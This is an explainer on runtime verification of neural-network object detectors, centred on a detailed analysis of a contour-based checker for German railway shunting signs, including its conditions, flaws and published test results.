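# Runtime verification of neural network perception with geometric properties

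## Object detectors, their errors, and checking them at run time

Runtime verification of neural network perception means checking a network's description of its surroundings while the system that depends on it is running. In geometric checks, a separate program measures shapes, angles, sizes or positions in the sensor data and tests them against a written condition that a real object of the detected kind should meet. If the network detects a triangular warning sign, for example, the program might look for three straight edges of roughly equal length. Engineers have tried such checks on railway signs, lane markings and obstacles in front of cars. Most of the interest comes from transport, where a wrong reading can cause a collision and good test scores alone rarely make a convincing case for safety.

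### What a detector returns

The network is usually an object detector, which takes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns a list of detections. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes the usual three parts of a detection: a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Four numbers define the box: two for the position of a corner and one each for width and height. Engineers choose a confidence threshold and discard every detection below it. Raising the threshold removes more doubtful detections, including some that are correct.

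To score a detector, its developers need images in which somebody has already marked the real objects. These marks are the ground truth. A detected box almost never coincides with the marked one to the pixel, so the developers measure how far the two agree. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

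Suppose a sign fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and the total area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. This box would pass the threshold of 0.5 that most applications accept, but fail the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues required for a network that finds runways during landing, where position matters more.

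Two further figures summarise performance over many objects. Precision is the share of reported objects that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With TP for correct detections, FP for false detections and FN for missed objects:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Say an image contains five signs and the detector returns four boxes: two near-perfect ones, the shifted box from above, and one around a lamp. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, three of the four detections are right (precision 0.75) and the detector found three of the five signs (recall 0.60). At 0.7, the shifted box counts as a false detection and its sign as missed, so precision falls to 0.50 and recall to 0.40, even though the network hasn't changed. Figures from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same threshold.

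### Four ways to be wrong

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four errors that a detector can make on a single image: missing an object, reporting a ghost (an object that is not there), giving a real object the wrong class (such as "car" for a pedestrian), and drawing a box that is too big or too small. Ghosts and wrong classes are both false detections, but a wrong class usually produces a missed object too, because a pedestrian labelled as a car is absent from the detector's list of pedestrians. The IoU threshold determines whether a wrong size counts as an error.

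Which of these errors is dangerous depends on how the rest of the system uses the output. On a railway, a ghost sign is dangerous if it gives permission to move. For a car, missing an object is the more obvious danger. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to identify her robustly. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, cites this case and an analysis of nearly 160,000 disengagements, which occur when an automated driving system hands over or loses control. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them. The paper attributes another 53% to perception indirectly, through its effect on planning and through bad weather or roads, but this connection is much looser.

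The confidence score gives poor warning of these errors. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1. That network was a classifier, which is simpler than a detector and assigns one label to a whole image, but detectors also make false reports with high scores. The score is even less useful for missed objects. *TRIM* (2026), a study of detectors for laser-scanner data, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and therefore no score to inspect.

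### Runtime verification without the truth

Runtime verification predates its use on neural networks, and the term dates from a 2001 workshop. The method needs a property, which is a precise condition that is either true or false; a stream of observations from a running system; and a checker that evaluates the property as the observations arrive. For ordinary software, a simple property is that a program may fetch the next item of a list only after confirming that another item exists. The checker monitors the program's calls and raises an alarm at the first fetch without a confirmation. It covers only the run it observes, whereas a proof about the program would cover all possible runs, but it works on the actual program and does not require a mathematical model of it.

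The list example is easy because the monitor can directly observe whether the program made the call. A perception monitor cannot directly observe whether a pedestrian is standing on the road, and the system uses a neural network because it has no better way to find out. Cheng and colleagues treat this missing ground truth as the central difficulty of the field, since none of their four errors can be detected directly while the system runs. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) states the same restriction mathematically. Its monitor receives the history of observations but never the history of true states, so it can only give a lower bound, holding with a chosen probability, on how well the true state satisfies a property.

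So a checker has to infer errors from other evidence, and Cheng and colleagues distinguish four sources. One is redundancy, usually a second sensor. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a check that calculates which radar echoes a vehicle with the predicted position, size and heading should produce, and compares them with the echoes the radar received. Redundancy is harder to achieve with a single camera. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so a second check of the same image tends to rely on another network with its own weaknesses.

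Geometric checks rely mainly on domain knowledge, such as the facts that cars stay on the ground and that regulations fix the shapes of traffic signs. A classical image-processing program can look for such a shape without training. Checks can also test whether detections are consistent over time, because a real lorry does not vanish for one frame and return in the next.

The remaining source is the network's own internals. A monitor of neuron activations records which neurons switch on for the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces a pattern outside that record. It needs no description of the object, but *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that some failures occur while the internal features look normal. The monitor's alarms are also hard to interpret, because a rule about neuron values means little to a safety engineer, who could inspect and dispute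 a rule such as "the two halves of the sign differ too much in area".

However, someone must write the properties that encode domain knowledge, usually a new one for every class of object. Dario and colleagues call checks on the features of predicted boxes highly application-specific. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a formal specification is usually incomplete and may capture only some necessary aspects of safety. Checking a necessary condition can expose a wrong detection but cannot confirm that a detection is correct.

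A checker can also make errors, either by accepting a wrong detection (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). A stricter property usually causes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. A checker that can only reject detections can raise precision but never recall. In the example with five signs and an IoU threshold of 0.5, removing the box around the lamp raises precision from 0.75 to 1.00, but recall stays at 0.60 because the checker cannot recover the two signs that the detector missed. If the checker also removes one of the correct boxes, recall drops to 0.40.

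A run-time checker also needs to detect errors quickly. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car whose perception runs at ten frames per second. At 50 km/h, such a car travels about 1.4 metres between frames, so a checker that waits several frames for certainty leaves the car less distance to brake.

### Why a proof in advance does not settle the matter

It seems better to prove the network correct before deploying it, and there are tools for this. Given a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, they try to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. When they fail, they can often produce a counterexample.

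The obstacle to formally verifying a perception network is writing down the condition that its output should satisfy. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, ask how to specify mathematically, without statistics, that a classifier will correctly classify pedestrians, and conclude that this is impossible in any form that verification tools could use. A formula over pixels would have to be true of every person in every coat, posture and light, and false of every statue and poster. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, add that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they have no short, explicit statement of what the output should be for a given input, which they could otherwise program directly.

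What the tools can prove is something more modest, local robustness. An engineer takes one image $I_0$ on which the network is right, allows every pixel to change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and asks for a proof that the output stays acceptable:

$$\forall I:\ |I - I_0| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(I) \text{ is acceptable}$$

For a detector, "acceptable" might mean that the class stays the same and the IoU stays above 0.5. In *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024) tried to verify this for a 46-million-parameter version of the popular detector YOLOv5. Memory limits forced them to shrink the images to 64 × 48 pixels, and every attempt ended in a counterexample or a timeout. They did obtain guarantees at a noise level of 0.0001 for other networks, which located handwritten digits and runways, but at 0.01 the tool found counterexamples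 for these networks too. The detector benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) is similar in scale, using a cut-down version of an older YOLO network and images of 52 × 52 pixels.

The tools may eventually handle full-size detectors, but the benefit would be limited because each theorem covers only the immediate neighbourhood of one labelled image, and a camera on a moving vehicle will almost never record that image again. To try to overcome this limit, Serrano and colleagues trained a second network to generate the view of a lane marker from any given distance and angle. They then sought proofs that the perception network would estimate the distance to within 0.25 metres for every view in a range. Their images measured only 16 × 16 pixels, and the proof holds only for images that the second network can generate. Whether real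 roads look like those images remains an empirical question.

A geometric check at run time does not require a definition of the object class. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) acknowledge that an image class is often hard to define precisely, and they instead write conditions on features that a program can detect. Their checker tests the contours inside the box around a German shunting sign. Signs suit this approach, but it is much harder to imagine an equally precise condition for pedestrians.

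### Certified control

Adding a checker helps only if the checker is easier to trust than the network. Jackson and colleagues set three requirements for a checker in an autonomous car. It should be verifiable, meaning small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing. It should also be tolerant enough not to brake on an empty motorway, and sensitive enough to prevent accidents over a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional safety monitor, which has its own simplified perception, cannot meet all three.

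In their example, a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from obstacles. A monitor needs a filtering algorithm to tell the two apart, but the algorithm makes the monitor hard to verify. Without the filter, the designers have to choose what percentage of the points must be close reflections before the car brakes. Snow may trigger the brakes if the threshold is 10%, but the car may hit a motorcycle if it is 90%.

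Certified control is a proposed solution in which the main controller, which includes the neural networks, does all the difficult interpretation and assembles a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action (say, to drive on at the present speed), a selection of sensor data and, where necessary, an interpretation of the data, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensors sign their data cryptographically so that the controller cannot invent readings. The checker tests the certificate against conditions that the designers fixed beforehand. It allows the action if the certificate passes, and otherwise blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

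The scheme relies on the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Similarly, the controller may use any method to find its evidence, however opaque, and a bug in that method does not matter as long as the check catches the bad result. This shrinks the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the safety claim to hold, to the checker, the sensors, and the brakes and steering with their low-level control. In the LiDAR experiment by Jackson and colleagues, the checker took 32 lines of code and the controller's side took 2,162, though all but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries.

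One drawback is that the checker intervenes whenever a bug in the controller produces a bad certificate, even if the action is safe. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has just failed, but admit that this becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky. Checking an answer can also be as hard as finding it. They mention the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. A "yes" is easy to check, because the answer can come with a matching of the points, while a "no" seems to require a search through every possible matching. Object detection has a similar asymmetry. The checker can test the claim that a box contains a sign by examining that part of the image, but to test the claim that the image contains nothing else, it needs evidence that covers the whole scene.

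The most similar idea in computer science is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. A program comes with a formal proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never writing to memory outside its own area. The receiving computer can check the proof quickly and then run the code without trusting whoever wrote it. Guajardo and colleagues, who belong to the same research effort as Jackson, acknowledge the resemblance. In both approaches, an untrusted party does the hard work and a small trusted program checks it. But a proof about code covers every future run of the program, so one check is enough, whereas a perception certificate covers one scene at one moment, and the controller must produce another for the next. Guajardo and colleagues say that guarantees covering every case are impossible for perception. The evidence also differs, since a proof about code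 follows from the definition of the programming language, while a perception certificate depends on LiDAR measurements.

Roßbach and Leuschel's railway version simplifies the architecture. Its certificate consists of the image, the class and the bounding box, with no proposed action, and the checker finds the contours itself. The checker therefore does a little perception, and the trusted base now includes feature extraction, the step from pixels to measured shapes. Jackson and colleagues accept some of this too in their lane-line checks, where the checker runs standard image-processing routines. The compromise is sensible because these routines are far simpler than a neural network.

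### What the word "formal" can cover

The word "formal" often appears in descriptions of such checkers and can refer to any of three independent claims, each of which requires different evidence.

One claim is that the code evaluates the formula correctly, meaning that the checker accepts a set of measurements exactly when the formula is true of them. This claim is about a program and can be proved mathematically. Jackson and colleagues proved it by hand for their LiDAR checker. Roßbach and Leuschel state the corresponding requirement for their checker and say they have not yet verified the prototype against it.

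Another claim is that the formula describes the object class, so that anything satisfying it is a sign of that kind, or a clear road. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a separate step, under the heading "Specification Implies Requirement". They could prove it for LiDAR because their requirement was itself geometric: no obstacle above a certain width and height within the stopping distance. Even so, the formula does not distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. No comparable proof is available for signs, and Roßbach and Leuschel show an image that meets all their conditions for a stop sign but depicts something else. Tests can estimate how often this happens on a given set of images but cannot rule it out.

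The last claim is that the measured features describe the object in the world. Jackson and colleagues staged a failure of this claim with a model car. They laid one strip of tape on the floor and raised another on a platform, so that the two looked like an ordinary pair of lane lines from the camera's position. A correct program with a sensible formula about parallel lines could have accepted them, because their geometry was right in the image, though not in the room. A checker that also received LiDAR points rejected the raised line, but it relied on the controller's estimate of where the ground was, which it could not check.

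## Checking a railway sign by its contours

### Three signs that differ in the angle of a bar

Roßbach and Leuschel developed their checker within KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for trains. The test case is a self-driving freight locomotive that must obey small trackside signs in a shunting yard. The checker covers three of these signs, Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7. Each has a black bar across a round white disc, and only the direction of the bar differs. The bar is horizontal in Sh0, rises to the right in Sh1 and is vertical in Wn7, according to the federal railway authority's compilation of the signal rules (Eisenbahn-Bundesamt, *Zusammenstellung der Bestimmungen der Eisenbahn-Signalordnung 1959*, 2015).

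Sh0 is an order to stop, and Sh1 lifts it. Derailers are devices on the rail that deliberately push unauthorised vehicles off the track. Wn7 means that a derailer is out of the way, and Sh0 at the same spot means that it is on the rail. Sh0 also stands at the end of dead-end tracks and at turntables that trains must not enter. If Sh0 were mistaken for Sh1 or Wn7, a locomotive could derail, hit the buffers or, as Roßbach and Leuschel point out, run into another train.

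They treat Sh1 and Wn7 alike, as signals of safe passage, but the official rules are narrower. Wn7 gives no permission to move, and the driver still needs the consent of the points operator. Sh1 has the same limited meaning at a derailer, where railways may use it in place of Wn7. Next to a main signal at stop, however, Sh1 lifts the stop for shunting movements. Confusing the two signs may therefore look harmless, but if software reads every Sh1 as permission to move, mistaking Wn7 for Sh1 could lead to an unauthorised movement.

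A map of the yard doesn't resolve the confusion. *Other Signals*, a page of annotated photographs of German railway signs, includes a derailer with a single box that can display either Sh0 or a sign for "derailer off". The map can show that a sign stands there, but not which way the bar currently points.

### From a bounding box to two angles

The black bar cuts the white disc into two roughly half-round pieces. The checker measures these pieces and never locates the bar itself.

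The check starts from the certificate, which contains the image, the reported class and the bounding box. It crops the image to the box, resizes the crop to 206 by 206 pixels and converts it to greyscale, so that each pixel has one brightness value instead of three colour values. Because every crop has the same size, the same limits can apply to near and distant signs.

Resizing also changes angles unless the box was already square. If the box is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, a line at angle $\theta$ comes out at an angle $\theta'$ with

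$$\tan\theta' = \frac{w}{h}\,\tan\theta$$

Resizing the detected box to a square doesn't change the direction of horizontal and vertical bars, but it can change the angle of Sh1's diagonal. This can help when the sign is seen from the side. The disc then looks like a narrow ellipse with a steeper bar, and stretching a tight box back into a square restores the original angle. But if the detector includes part of the pole and draws a box twice as high as it is wide, a 45-degree bar comes out at 26.6 degrees, and a line fitted through the squashed halves is flatter still. The checker would then reject a correct Sh1 because of a badly drawn box.

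**Finding contours.** A contour is the border of a connected region, stored as a list of points. Roßbach and Leuschel use the function findContours from OpenCV, a popular image-processing library, and cite a border-following algorithm that Suzuki and Abe published in 1985. The algorithm works on an image in which every pixel is either 0 or 1. It scans the rows from left to right until it steps from a 0 to a 1 on a border that it hasn't recorded yet. It then examines the eight neighbouring pixels in a fixed rotation, moves to the next 1 on the border and repeats this until it is back at the start, where it resumes the scan. A step from a 1 to a 0 can reveal a hole, whose border the algorithm follows in the same way, so a ring produces two contours, one inside the other.

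findContours treats every pixel above zero as a 1, so in an unprocessed grey photograph it would merge nearly the whole crop into a single region. The code almost certainly converted the photograph to zeros and ones first, but Roßbach and Leuschel don't describe how. The usual way is to choose a brightness threshold and set every brighter pixel to 1, which would leave the two white halves as separate regions. Another is to mark only the pixels where brightness changes sharply.

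**Measuring area.** A contour is a polygon with many short sides, so its area follows from the coordinates of its $n$ points by what is known as the shoelace formula:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i\,y_{i+1} - x_{i+1}\,y_i)\right|$$

The last term of the sum pairs the last point with the first. For a rectangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 3), the terms are 0, 12, 12 and 0, and half their sum is 12. On a pixel grid, these corners are the centres of the corner pixels of a 5 by 4 block, which contains 20 pixels. The formula therefore gives a smaller area than a pixel count would, but the difference is small for shapes as large as half a sign.

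**Fitting a line.** To find out which way a contour points, the checker fits a straight line through its points. Roßbach and Leuschel don't name the fitting method. The basic one minimises the sum of the squared perpendicular distances between the points and the line. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ as the average coordinates, it needs three sums:

$$S_{xx}=\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \qquad S_{yy}=\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2 \qquad S_{xy}=\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

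The angle of the best line is then

$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{atan2}(2S_{xy},\ S_{xx}-S_{yy})$$

where atan2 is the arctangent that uses the signs of both its arguments to pick the right quadrant. The line runs in the direction in which the points spread out most. For the outline of a half-disc, this is the direction of the flat side, along which the variance is about 2.8 times as large as across it. The flat side borders the bar, so the fitted line has the bar's angle. A full disc spreads equally in all directions, and a line fitted through it could point anywhere.

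The checker converts the direction $v$ of the fitted line into degrees with a formula that compares it with $e_1$, a horizontal vector of length 1:

$$\sigma(c)=\frac{180\,\arccos(e_1\cdot v)}{\pi\,|v|}$$

The length $|v|$ should be inside the arccosine. This mistake has no effect for the vectors from OpenCV's line-fitting function, because they have length 1.

The checker also discards contours whose area is outside set limits. It then compares the remaining contours in pairs to find two with similar areas and angles. It accepts the detection if the angles of such a pair also fit the reported class, and rejects it otherwise.

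### The six conditions

Roßbach and Leuschel published the definition of the signs in 2023 and repeated it unchanged in 2025. In their notation, $C(I)$ is the set of contours found in the cropped image $I$, which has height $h$ and width $w$. $A(c)$ is the area of a contour and $\sigma(c)$ its angle. The image belongs to a class if $C(I)$ contains at least one pair $(c_1, c_2)$ that meets all six conditions:

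1. $|A(c_2) - A(c_1)| \le \delta_1 A(c_1)$: the areas are similar.
2. $|\sigma(c_2) - \sigma(c_1)| \le \delta_2\,\sigma(c_1)$: the angles are similar.
3. $\delta_3 h \le A(c_i) \le \delta_4 h$ for both contours: neither is too small or too large for the height.
4. $\delta_3 w \le A(c_i) \le \delta_4 w$ for both contours: the same for the width.
5. $c_1 \cap c_2 = \emptyset$: the contours have no point in common.
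6. $|\sigma(c_i) - a| \le 90\,\delta_5$ for both contours: each angle is close to the expected angle $a$.

The classes differ only in the expected angle $a$, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. In the prototype, $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_5$ are 0.2, $\delta_3$ is 0.1 and $\delta_4$ is 0.3. Conditions 1 and 2 therefore let $c_2$ differ from $c_1$ by up to 20% in area and in angle. Roßbach and Leuschel write each of these two conditions as a lower and an upper limit, which is equivalent.

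Condition 1 depends on the order of the pair. If $c_1$ has an area of 100 square pixels, an area of 80 is just large enough for $c_2$. If $c_1$ has an area of 80, the upper limit for $c_2$ is 96, so an area of 100 is too large. The definition requires only that some ordered pair meets the conditions, so either order will do, and the smaller area has to be at least 80% of the larger. A checker that tested each pair in only one order would be slightly stricter than the formula.

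With $\delta_5 = 0.2$, condition 6 allows a deviation of 90 × 0.2 = 18 degrees. Sh0 therefore covers angles up to 18 degrees, Sh1 covers 27 to 63 and Wn7 covers 72 to 108. Gaps of 9 degrees separate them. Neighbouring expected angles are 45 degrees apart, so for a tolerance of $\tau$ degrees the ranges stay separate only if

$$2\tau < 45^\circ, \quad\text{that is}\quad \tau < 22.5^\circ \ \text{ or } \ \delta_5 < 0.25$$

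At $\delta_5 = 0.3$ the tolerance would be 27 degrees, and a pair of contours at 20 degrees would count as both stop and track free. The prototype's value leaves a margin of 4.5 degrees. With that value, a stop sign that appears to lean by 20 degrees lies between the ranges accepted for the two signs, so the checker rejects it whatever class the detector reports. The checker could accept it as Sh1 only if it appeared to lean by at least 27 degrees and the detector also misclassified it as Sh1.

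This separation applies to a pair of contours, not to a whole image. If a crop contains one matching pair at 0 degrees and another at 45, it satisfies the definitions of both Sh0 and Sh1, and the checker will accept either class from the detector. This is more likely when the crop contains other objects.

A smaller tolerance would catch more wrong detections. Roßbach and Leuschel note that with a tolerance below 8 degrees, the checker would have rejected the image it wrongly accepted as a stop sign. But it would also reject genuine stop signs that lean by 8 degrees or more, for instance because of the camera's position.

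### One detection accepted, one rejected

The measurements in this table are invented. The detector reports Sh1 in both cases. It is right in one, but the other sign is a stop sign that leans slightly. For conditions 3 and 4, the table uses each contour's share of the crop's area, which is probably what Roßbach and Leuschel intended.

| | Sh1 reported as Sh1 | Sh0 reported as Sh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas (square pixels) | 10,200 and 9,400 | 9,900 and 10,500 |
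| Angles | 43° and 47° | 6° and 7° |
| 1. Similar areas | 8,160 ≤ 9,400 ≤ 12,240: pass | 7,920 ≤ 10,500 ≤ 11,880: pass |
| 2. Similar angles | 34.4 ≤ 47 ≤ 51.6: pass | 4.8 ≤ 7 ≤ 7.2: pass |
| 3 and 4. Size (10% to 30%) | 24% and 22%: pass | 23% and 25%: pass |
| 5. No common points | pass | pass |
| 6. Within 18° of 45° | 2° and 2° away: pass | 39° and 38° away: fail |
| Result | accept | reject |

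A real crop would contain more contours than these. A rivet of 310 square pixels would cover less than 1% of the crop, and the outline of the board behind the disc might enclose 90% of it. The size filter removes both before the search for pairs begins.

In the second case the checker prevents a dangerous error, since the locomotive would otherwise have treated a stop sign as permission to move. But it tests only the class that the detector reported. Although the same two contours would satisfy the definition of Sh0, the checker signals to the rest of the system only that the report of Sh1 was unsupported, not that there is a stop sign ahead.

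### Errors in the printed formula

Conditions 3 and 4 compare an area with a length. In a crop of 206 by 206 pixels, $\delta_3 h$ is 20.6 and $\delta_4 h$ is 61.8, so the conditions as printed accept only contours with an area between 20.6 and 61.8 square pixels, or about 5 to 8 pixels across. The halves in the examples are more than 150 times as large as the upper limit, so a checker that followed the formula exactly would discard them. The prototype accepted tens of thousands of detections in its tests, so it must have calculated something else.

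The most plausible explanation is that Roßbach and Leuschel meant a share of the crop's area. If the side of the crop is the unit of length, then $h = w = 1$, and both conditions become $0.1 \le A \le 0.3$. These limits suit the signs. If the disc touches all four sides of the crop and the bar takes up a fifth of its diameter, each half covers about 29% of the crop, just under the upper limit. The halves fall below the lower limit once the disc's diameter is less than about 58% of the crop's side.

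The tolerances don't fit a comparison of each contour's height and width with those of the crop, although that would also fix the units. Each half of a stop sign is almost as wide as the whole disc, far above a limit of 30%. Under the area reading, conditions 3 and 4 are identical because every crop is square after resizing.

A less obvious problem with condition 2 is that it allows the two angles to differ by 20% of the angle itself, so the allowance shrinks to almost nothing near 0 degrees. Angles of 45 and 50 degrees pass, since 50 lies between 36 and 54. Angles of 2 and 3 degrees fail whichever one the range is centred on, because the range is 1.6 to 2.4 around 2 and 2.4 to 3.6 around 3. Two whole-number angles of 4 degrees or less pass only if they are equal. But the halves of a Wn7 sign can differ by 15 degrees, at 75 and 90 degrees, and still count as similar.

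The condition is therefore strictest for the stop sign, especially one that appears perfectly level in the image. An absolute limit on the difference, such as 5 degrees for every class, would avoid this problem. Roßbach and Leuschel also define the angle as a positive whole number, which strictly speaking excludes 0, the ideal angle for Sh0.

Condition 2 may have affected a later experiment. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) ran the checker in a simulated shunting yard, and it rejected unexpectedly many correct stop signs in certain situations. They don't give a cause. If the code follows the printed condition, small measurement errors on level stop signs would produce such rejections, but contour finding could equally have failed on those images.

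Condition 6 has trouble with lines that lean slightly the other way. A line has no front or back, so $v$ and $-v$ describe the same line, but the arccosine gives different angles for them that add up to 180 degrees. A bar 2 degrees off the horizontal can come out as either 2 or 178 degrees. At 178 degrees it is almost level, yet condition 6 subtracts 0, gets 178 and rejects the sign. If one half of a sign comes out at 1 degree and the other at 179, condition 2 fails too. The correct difference between two line directions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is

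$$d(\alpha,\beta)=\min\big(|\alpha-\beta|,\ 180^\circ-|\alpha-\beta|\big)$$

which gives 2 degrees for 178 and 0.

Whether the prototype has this problem depends on which of the two vectors its line-fitting function returns. The formula for $\theta$ given earlier produces angles between −90 and 90 degrees, so its vectors never point to the left and $\sigma$ never exceeds 90. This removes the problem at 178 degrees, but $\sigma$ is then the same for a line that rises to the right and one that falls equally steeply, because the product $e_1 \cdot v$ contains only the horizontal part of $v$. Both diagonals come out at 45 degrees, for example, so two strips that form a V would count as parallel and could pass as Sh1.

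Whether the checker accepts a mirrored Sh1 depends on which way the function's vectors can point. The mirrored bar falls to the right, so its angle is 135 degrees on a scale from 0 to 180. This is 90 degrees from the expected angle, and the checker rejects the sign. If the function returns only vectors that point to the right, the same bar measures 45 degrees and the checker accepts it. Rejection would be correct on a real railway, because the official description of Sh1 requires a bar that rises to the right.

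However, Roßbach and Leuschel created some of their test images by flipping signs horizontally, and they don't mention changing the labels. If a flipped Sh1 was still labelled Sh1, a checker that distinguished the two diagonals would have scored worse than one that confused them.

### What the conditions leave out

Roßbach and Leuschel say condition 5 requires that the areas of the two contours don't overlap. But they define contours as sets of points, and two borders can have no points in common even if one lies inside the other. For example, a white rectangular frame could measure 150 by 75 pixels on the outside and 140 by 65 on the inside. Its two borders would enclose 11,250 and 9,100 square pixels, or 27% and 21% of the crop. The smaller area is 81% of the larger, both angles are 0 and the borders never touch. If the program records inner borders as well as outer ones, this frame alone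 satisfies the definition of a stop sign.

The definition also omits the sign's most recognisable features. Roßbach and Leuschel introduce the signs as pairs of half-circles, but none of its conditions tests for roundness, colour, the disc or the bar. Any two contours of similar size and direction satisfy the definition, wherever they lie in the crop.

At least one other German sign, Ts3, appears to meet the conditions for Sh1. It permits a returning banking locomotive, which has helped to push a train from behind, to proceed. The Eisenbahn-Bundesamt describes it as a white square standing on one corner, with a black strip rising to the right. Sh1 has the same strip on a round disc. If the strip on Ts3 runs parallel to the sides of the square, it leaves two equal white rectangles with their long sides at 45 degrees. If the strip's width is also a fifth of the square's side, each rectangle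 covers about 20% of a tight crop, and all six conditions hold when conditions 3 and 4 are read as shares of the area.

This matters only if the detector mistakes Ts3 for Sh1, and the checker catches some similar errors. For example, Roßbach and Leuschel show a real points indicator that their detector reported as Sh1 and the checker rejected. But a condition on the shape of the outer border would help with Ts3, because a program can easily distinguish a circle from a square.

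The description of the program mentions the comparison of areas and angles but not condition 5, so the prototype may not test for overlap at all. The program looks for two similar contours and then tests their angles against the expected one, but it is unclear whether it tries other pairs if that test fails. If it stops at the first similar pair, it could reject a sign because two irrelevant shapes came first, whereas the formula allows any pair in the crop to count. Rounding also matters, because an angle of 18.4 degrees fails condition 6 unless it is rounded to 18.

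These gaps limit what a proof of the code could show. Roßbach and Leuschel require the code to apply the conditions correctly, and they expect this to be easy to prove with standard tools. But a program that correctly applied conditions 3 and 4 as printed would discard both halves of every properly framed sign. If those two conditions were corrected, a program that met the requirement could still accept Ts3 as Sh1. Comparing the code with the formula would reveal neither error. Finding them requires evaluating the conditions on real signs, including signs that the checker should reject.

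## What the contour check removed, and at what cost

### Two tests on pasted signs

Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker in 2023 and again for their 2025 article. Both tests used detections by YOLOv8, a widely used detector, in three sizes: nano (3.2 million parameters), small (11.2 million) and medium (25.9 million). They had adapted these networks to railway signs using a custom set of images they labelled by hand. On test images from that set, the three sizes scored 0.83, 0.90 and 0.93 on mAP50, a measure that combines precision and recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and has a maximum of 1.

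No public collection of railway images covered these signs, so the researchers generated images to test the checker. They took a few sign pictures, altered them and pasted one to four at a time onto frames filmed from the front of a train. They flipped the signs horizontally, added speckled noise, blurred them, changed their brightness, and scaled them to a size between 50 and 832 pixels and back. The 2023 test used footage from the web and had 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. For 2025 they regenerated the whole set with videos from the project's partners, which gave 45,472 images with 74,935 signs. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the project's final report, add that they used the generated images only for testing, not training.

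The check removed nearly every false detection in both tests, along with 9% to 19% of the correct ones. The percentages in this table were calculated from the published counts.

| Test and model | Correct detections, before → after | False detections, before → after | Share of false detections rejected | Share of correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, nano | 25,514 → 21,714 | 4,597 → 2 | 99.96% | 14.9% |
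| 2023, small | 26,790 → 22,831 | 3,545 → 3 | 99.92% | 14.8% |
| 2023, medium | 22,728 → 20,460 | 5,944 → 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 2025, nano | 40,563 → 32,902 | 17,440 → 1 | 99.99% | 18.9% |
| 2025, small | 49,052 → 39,843 | 3,044 → 1 | 99.97% | 18.8% |
| 2025, medium | 41,598 → 37,793 | 10,135 → 0 | 100% | 9.1% |

Leuschel and colleagues report that the checker rejected correct detections when the sign was too small in the image or the box had shifted too far. They also write that it told the three signs apart in 100% of cases when the image quality was sufficient. The last column gives some idea of how often the quality was insufficient.

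Image quality may also explain why the medium network lost the smallest share. In 2025 the small network made 7,454 more correct detections than the medium one, but only 2,050 more passed the check. Perhaps many of the extra detections were of signs that the medium network had not reported and that were too blurred for the contour search.

### Why the published recall barely fell

For the nano network in 2025, Roßbach and Leuschel give a recall of 0.71 before the check and 0.66 after it. This is a relative drop of 7%, but the network lost 19% of its correct detections. The two percentages should be equal because the number of real signs is fixed.

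They aren't, because the denominator changed. Write $N$ for the number of signs, $D$ for the number of detections before the check and $TP$ for the number of correct detections that remain. All six recall values published in 2025 then fit

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + (N - D)}$$

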